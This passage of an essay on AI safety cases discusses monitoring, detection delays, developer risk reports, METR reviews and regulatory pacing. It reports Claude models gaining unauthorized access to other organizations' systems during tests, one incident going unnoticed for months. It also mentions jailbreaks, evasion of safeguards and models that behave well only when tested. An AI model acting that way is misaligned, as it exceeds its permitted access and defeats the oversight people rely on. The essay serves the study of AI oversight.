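| Average failures up to the first catch | 10 | 10 |

The large service discovers the problem 100 times sooner, but each service has had ten failures by the time it does. If a fix takes another five days, the large service will have five more failures on average and the small one 0.05.

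The time saved matters when the developer can still prevent or repair the damage. If the failures are jailbroken answers that help with projects lasting months, finding out after ten days may let the developer stop most of those projects. If one failure in 100 immediately did irreversible damage, the ten failures before the developer first catches one would cause an average of 0.1 such events on either service. When even one event would be too many, the developer can't rely on repeated failures to reveal the problem.

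Anthropic separates these situations in its August 2026 Risk Report, which makes separate claims about reversible and irreversible threats from its models' internal use. It considers catastrophic harm from either likely to be mitigated. Mowshowitz summarizes the argument about reversible threats as being that a model would have to think about causing harm so often before succeeding that monitoring would catch it at least once. He doubts this, partly because the warning signs might look like misbehavior that developers already see and tolerate. He also points out that Anthropic ran tests in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a review of past records.

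The review of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the review missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic came across them in August while preparing records for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access, and found no other incident of similar or worse severity.

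The wider search shows how useful a large record can be, but the January incident still went unnoticed for about seven months. The table's 10% chance of detection applies only if the system keeps a record and someone is looking for the right problem. Otherwise the chance is zero, and higher volume only adds failures.

### Progress at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, offers early guidelines for safety cases for training rather than release. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behavior. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and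 acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

These guidelines add a unit that limits on use don't cover, since a model can do damage during training, before it has any customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, also covers the later stages. It describes containing models in isolated environments during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely when staff use them, and protecting against misuse and misalignment at scale after release.

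Some of these measures shorten the response time. Training now runs without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). That is far quicker than the month in the example safety case, but it makes almost no difference to the total delay if a problem goes unnoticed for seven months before anyone gives the order.

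Anthropic's Risk Reports are closer to a safety case for a whole company, since they define misalignment risk as a sum over everything the covered models do and support the rating with numbered claims. But outsiders often have to take the evidence on trust. In their October 2026 review of the misalignment section, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Reviewers who have only the report can check whether its conclusions follow from the stated evidence, but not whether Anthropic left something out. The METR reviewers changed none of their conclusions after Anthropic saw the draft, and they expect future reviews to have different terms.

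A reviewer with more access did find omissions, although it was hardly independent. Anthropic let an instance of its own model, Mythos 5, read internal messages, documents and code, then asked it whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything the company knew. The Next Web reports that the model's review described the section as largely faithful but one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports." The review also criticized Anthropic for entirely redacting one of the most informative incidents. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report without fully addressing them.

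METR had much better access when it reviewed a different section. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic provided a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold already. A developer and its reviewer can therefore agree about the risk but disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, even when the reviewer has good access.

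### Westover's objection

Such disagreements are central to Westover's (2026) argument in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post for the AI Futures Project. He criticizes a proposal that would require a company to convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and to halt development if it could not. In his view, nobody currently knows how to make a compelling case, even in theory, that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so safety cases would rest on "unprincipled judgements." He expects that, under strong pressure to let development continue, auditors would probably approve dangerous models, and companies would carry on as before with official approval. Auditors could also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety.

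The worked example shows how this could happen. If evading the safeguards took 250 hours instead of 400, the model would add about 0.2 successes a year, twice the limit. But the developer could assume that attackers would spend 150 hours on average instead of 200, and no test could show that this was wrong. The estimate would then fall to just under 0.1, and the model would pass.

Westover also argues that blocking dangerous deployments is not enough. Someone could steal a company's methods before it deploys anything, and a company that plans to stop only when danger is close may not be able to stop in time. Safety cases for training runs, like those OpenAI is working toward, would apply earlier, and Clymer and colleagues forecast a month ahead to leave time to stop. Neither approach would prevent theft, and the forecast helps only if a month is long enough.

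He wants governments to slow AI development now, while researchers turn risk assessment into a mature science. One of his suggested stopgaps would bar companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research. A regulator could enforce that by checking dates, without evaluating a complicated argument.

But someone would still have to judge whether six months was better than three or twelve, and the rule would not show how much risk remained. The strongest reply to Westover is that every way of deciding how fast to go involves judgement, and a safety case at least shows where the judgement lies. An auditor who sees 150 hours can ask what supports that figure and recalculate the result with 200. Clymer and colleagues similarly think that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none, if people treat its results with caution.

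A regulator could also set values for the inputs that nobody can measure. British aviation officials did something similar when they assumed that every aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions. If every AI company had to use the same figure for attackers' patience, none could pass by choosing a convenient one, and the result would depend more on the hours that red teamers measure. The common figure might be wrong, but the error would apply to every company, and the regulator could correct it openly.

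This reply works best for misuse by novices, where red teamers can measure an important part of the chain and projects take weeks. Clymer and colleagues accept that their kind of safety case is hard to justify when a few requests can cause significant harm, or when there are too many routes to harm for a test set to represent. Such a case is even harder to justify for misaligned models. Red teamers can stand in for novices because they are at least as skilled, but testers have no comparable stand-in for a model that behaves well only during tests.
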